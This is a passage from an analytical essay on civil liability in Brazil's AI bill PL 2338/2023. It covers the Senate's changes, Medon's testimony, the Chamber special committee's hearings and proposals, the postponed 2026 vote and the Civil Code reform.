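On prevention, Mulholland contrasts Brazil's choice with the European Union's AI Act, but that law uses risk classes to set regulatory duties, as the approved bill still does. Other changes in the Senate strengthen her argument that the 2023 scheme gave companies an incentive to prevent harm. Gomes told the committee on 5 December that companies' preliminary risk assessment had changed from an obligation to a recommended practice, and that the rules on impact assessments were looser. When companies have weaker duties before an accident, the prospect of paying for it afterwards matters more.

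A change made at the same meeting also supports keeping compensation separate from risk classes. Gomes had just removed the systems used by internet applications from the high-risk list, citing the category's vagueness and the need to protect freedom of expression. Under the two-level scheme, that change would also have moved people harmed by those systems from strict liability to presumed fault. In the approved text, risk is only one of several criteria, so a political compromise about regulation has less effect on what victims must prove.

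Mulholland suspects that the Senate's choice served companies that did not want stricter liability. She infers this mainly from the content of the rules. The history gives her suspicion more mixed support, since the consumer group Idec had asked for the same reference, though together with strict liability.

Her concern about unpredictable judgments is harder to answer. The IAB had raised it in July 2024, when it asked for compulsory insurance and strict liability for all AI systems. It argued that uncertainty harms competition more than clear rules that favour victims do. A defender of Medon's view has to accept some uncertainty, because judges need room to treat different activities differently. But job applicants would bear much of the burden. Until a higher court settled whether automated hiring is a risky activity, two people rejected by the same program could face different liability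 rules in different courts.

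## What Medon asked of the Chamber and where the bill stands

On 4 December 2024, in the same slides in which he opposed a separate liability regime, Medon asked for a stronger right to a review of automated decisions. Carla, the rejected job applicant, might prefer such a review to years in court. Medon also urged Congress to pass the bill and keep it as one general law based on risks and rights, and he called for public investment in AI alongside regulation. The bill was still in the Senate, so the deputies who heard him could not yet act on it.

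### One general law and a stronger right to review

Medon described the bill as mature and said many disciplines and sectors had contributed to it. He wanted to keep its "horizontal" model, in which one law covers banks, hospitals and employers, imposes more duties on riskier systems and gives rights to the people they affect. He said this focus on rights had won praise abroad, and he wanted more of it. He proudly called it a *jabuticaba*, a Brazilian fruit whose name is slang for something that exists only in Brazil, though Brazilians often use the word mockingly.

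Medon most wanted to expand the right to review, which he considered a gap in Brazil's data protection law, probably because the law lets people request a review of decisions that a machine makes alone but doesn't require a human to do the reviewing. In Carla's case, a recruiter might notice that the program had marked her down for a break she took to raise a child, and put her back on the shortlist. The review might also produce evidence for a lawsuit. But it would not help Ana, whose leg the van broke, so a right to review can only supplement liability rules.

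Medon also praised the bill for adopting the OECD's definition of an AI system, because companies that work across borders benefit from a common definition. He suggested small corrections, including a reference to systems that keep adapting after release. The definition also affects compensation, because article 37, on the burden of proof, helps only victims of AI systems. Ordinary software like the Post Office's Horizon would probably fall outside the definition.

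Most of the slides concerned image rights. Medon proposed requiring companies to get people's permission before using their image or voice commercially to train AI, requiring labels on deepfakes, and setting conditions for digitally recreating the dead.

### Innovation and rights

Medon called the choice between regulation and innovation a false dichotomy and cited Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. Bradford argues that Europe's technology companies lag behind American ones mainly because of factors such as a fragmented market and a shortage of investment capital, rather than strict rules. If she is right, weakening people's rights may do little to promote innovation.

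Medon compared regulation to a medicine that sustains life at the right dose and kills in excess. This makes his position more moderate than the phrase "false dichotomy" suggests, but also less useful for settling disputes, because a company and a consumer group could both accept the comparison and still disagree about how much regulation is right. He thought Brazil already had enough regulation of liability.

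Medon's request for public investment follows from Bradford's argument, because looser rules will not fund an industry held back by a shortage of money. He wanted the government to update its AI strategy and carry out the proposed Brazilian AI Plan, so that Brazil would develop technology as well as legislation.

These were all recommendations. The slides contain no forecast of whether or when Congress would pass the bill.

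### The special committee

The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee chaired by Luísa Canziani, who had written the 2021 substitute text that made fault-based liability the general rule for AI. The rapporteur is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba. The committee's work plan, *Plano de Trabalho* (Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023, 2025), provided for hearings and seminars, then a report, and finally a debate and vote in the committee.

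Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025), in *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, count 12 hearings between May and September 2025, the first held only to agree the work plan. Of the outside speakers, 33.1 percent came from the private sector, 27.7 percent from government, 21.6 percent from civil society and 15 percent from the technical and scientific community. The hearings they list covered subjects such as regulatory models, fundamental rights, copyright, infrastructure and public services, but none was devoted to civil liability. The commission of jurists had held a separate hearing on that subject in 2022. Perhaps most participants thought the Senate's reliance on existing law had settled the question, or the groups that asked to speak cared more about copyright and data centres.

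Regional seminars began on 10 October, and Canziani said they would look at successful uses of AI in Brazil. One took place in Fortaleza on 24 November, according to *Informação Técnica* (Carneiro and Fernandes, 2025), a summary by two of the Chamber's legislative consultants.

The right to review that Medon asked for met some resistance. Carneiro and Fernandes also summarized the hearing of 16 September, where Renan Gaya, of the federal ministry for management and innovation in public services, proposed limiting human review in government to fully automated decisions. Where a system only assists an official, citizens would get an explanation of the criteria instead. This would save work, but an official who approves whatever score appears on the screen has not really decided separately. The people affected by such approvals may need a review as much as those whom a machine rejects outright.

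A different bill may give some people what Medon wanted. In June 2026, the Chamber's science, technology and innovation committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill includes human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for discrimination. But it would be a separate law for consumers only, and Medon wanted one law for everyone. Carla might gain nothing from it, since she is not a consumer of the program that rejected her.

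### Liability proposals made to the Chamber

At the September hearing, Jonathan Goudinho of IBM Brasil said that the law should hold AI developers and deployers responsible, not make them immune. He objected to how the bill divides their duties. Article 25 requires both to assess a system's impact on people, but a company that sells access to a language model may not know whether a customer will use it in a shop or to diagnose disease. Goudinho suggested that the developer give the deployer the information needed for the assessment.

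This proposal concerns duties before an accident, but it could also affect who pays afterwards. Where liability depends on fault, a developer could more easily show that it had been careful if the law did not require it to assess how its customers use the system. The fruit exporter might then have a claim only against the haulier. Strict liability would not change in the same way, because it does not depend on fault.

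Goudinho also asked for a "safe harbour", under which companies that follow technical standards and international good practice would be presumed to comply with the law. PL 21/2020 had contained a similar idea. Victims would lose little if the presumption applied only to regulators' inspections and fines, but it could undo much of article 37 if courts extended it to damages claims. A judge might order the haulier to prove that it took care, and the haulier could do so by showing that it had followed a standard.

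Marcos Ferrari of Conexis, which represents telecommunications companies, wanted the bill to exclude his sector altogether. He argued that AI used to manage networks does not affect fundamental rights. That exclusion would also deny article 37 to victims of the sector's AI systems. Consumers could still ask a judge to reverse the burden of proof under the CDC, but a business that lost money because of a network failure might have no equivalent option.

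The federal government made the clearest request for a new liability rule. Câmara dos Deputados's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025) records that João Brant, the presidency's secretary for digital policy, spoke to the committee on 10 September about deepfakes used in fraud. He said that online fraud and scams had affected about half of Brazilians, directly or through close relatives. Scammers often use the faces of well-known people, such as the doctor Drauzio Varella. Brant wanted AI systems to bear "some level of responsibility" when they generate criminal deepfakes of public figures or brands. He argued that a social network's operator may not know that a video is fake, whereas a generative system receives the request to make it.

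Brant's argument is strongest when the fraud is obvious from the request, as when someone asks for a video of Varella recommending a miracle cure. It is weaker when the request could equally be for a parody, which Brant also wanted to protect. He did not specify who would pay or whether liability would depend on fault. Such a rule could still help victims, because existing law does not make clear that a program is defective when it produces exactly what its user requested.

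Alexandre Gonçalves de Amorim, who heads the federal data-processing company Serpro, came closer to the principle behind the 2023 text. He told the September hearing that high-risk systems bring greater responsibility for those behind them if harm occurs. Carneiro and Fernandes record no proposed wording, so he may have been describing the bill as he understood it.

Some speakers compared a general-purpose model to an engine and the finished system to a car, and wanted separate rules for each. Rodrigues and colleagues report that experts who made this distinction also wanted clearer rules on responsibility. The comparison is useful for Ana, who can identify the company running the van but not the one that trained its vision model. It does not settle which company should pay her, or whether both should.

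Civil society groups concentrated on prevention. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) has seven chapters of proposed amendments, none of them on civil liability. The organization asked for a right to object when companies use personal data to train AI, and for a definition of vulnerable groups. Better preventive rules might reduce the number of victims, but they would not determine who compensates people who are still harmed. Idec had been more direct in 2024, when it asked the Senate for strict and joint liability.

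None of these proposals would fully restore the 2023 scheme. Brant's would create an AI-only rule for one kind of harm. Amorim's remark, if deputies turned it into law, would restore the link between a system's risk class and liability. The industry proposals would leave liability under the Civil Code and the CDC, though a safe harbour that covered damages would in effect be a separate rule favouring companies.

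### The postponed vote

According to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, the president of the Chamber, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week on 9 June 2026. Ribeiro had not finished his report, a procedural block was holding up the Chamber's agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first. If deputies amend the bill, it has to return to the Senate, so a deputy who wanted to restore strict liability for high-risk systems would have to persuade the Senate, which removed it.

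Eight days later, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (Sobreira, 2026) reported that Ribeiro had asked Congress to prioritise a bill on incentives for data centres and had ruled out adding the incentives to the AI bill. This is compatible with Medon's request for investment and regulation together, since he had not asked for them to be in the same statute.

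By 16 July, the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, as PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) shows. The liability articles the Senate approved appeared unchanged at that point, including the general reference to existing law that Mulholland criticized.

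### The Civil Code reform

PL 4/2025 would update the 2002 Civil Code, including its rules on civil liability. A temporary Senate committee is examining the reform and held a hearing on liability on 11 December 2025 (Senado Federal, 2025). Rodrigo Pacheco, who had introduced the AI bill, co-chaired the hearing with another senator. The committee met on 12 March 2026 to conclude its debates on liability (Senado Federal, 2026). Senator Carlos Portinho is responsible for that part of the reform.

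The reform matters because the AI bill relies on the Code for most harm outside consumer relations. A court would normally apply the Code in force when the harm occurred, so rewriting article 927 would change the outcome of AI cases even if Congress left the AI bill unchanged.

Much of the AI bill's effect depends on another statute, the Civil Code. Suppose a new article 927 of the Code limited strict liability to activities that endanger life or health. Carla would probably have to rely on fault, because a hiring program endangers neither. If the new article instead required judges to follow official risk classifications, and hiring stayed on the AI bill's high-risk list, she could expect strict liability. The Civil Code would then restore the link between risk classes and compensation.

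The reform would have affected the 2023 text less, because that text had its own liability rules and courts generally apply a specific rule over a general one. The reform would mainly have affected the questions those rules left open, such as how to prove causation.

This dependence supports Medon's position in one respect, because Congress could improve the rules for every activity at once and victims of AI would not be stuck with an outdated special regime. But when he called existing law satisfactory in December 2024, he was judging the Code as it then stood. A reform that narrowed article 927 would weaken his argument, while one that clarified which activities count as risky would address part of Mulholland's criticism. If deputies vote on the AI bill before the reform is complete, they will not know what the final liability rules will be.
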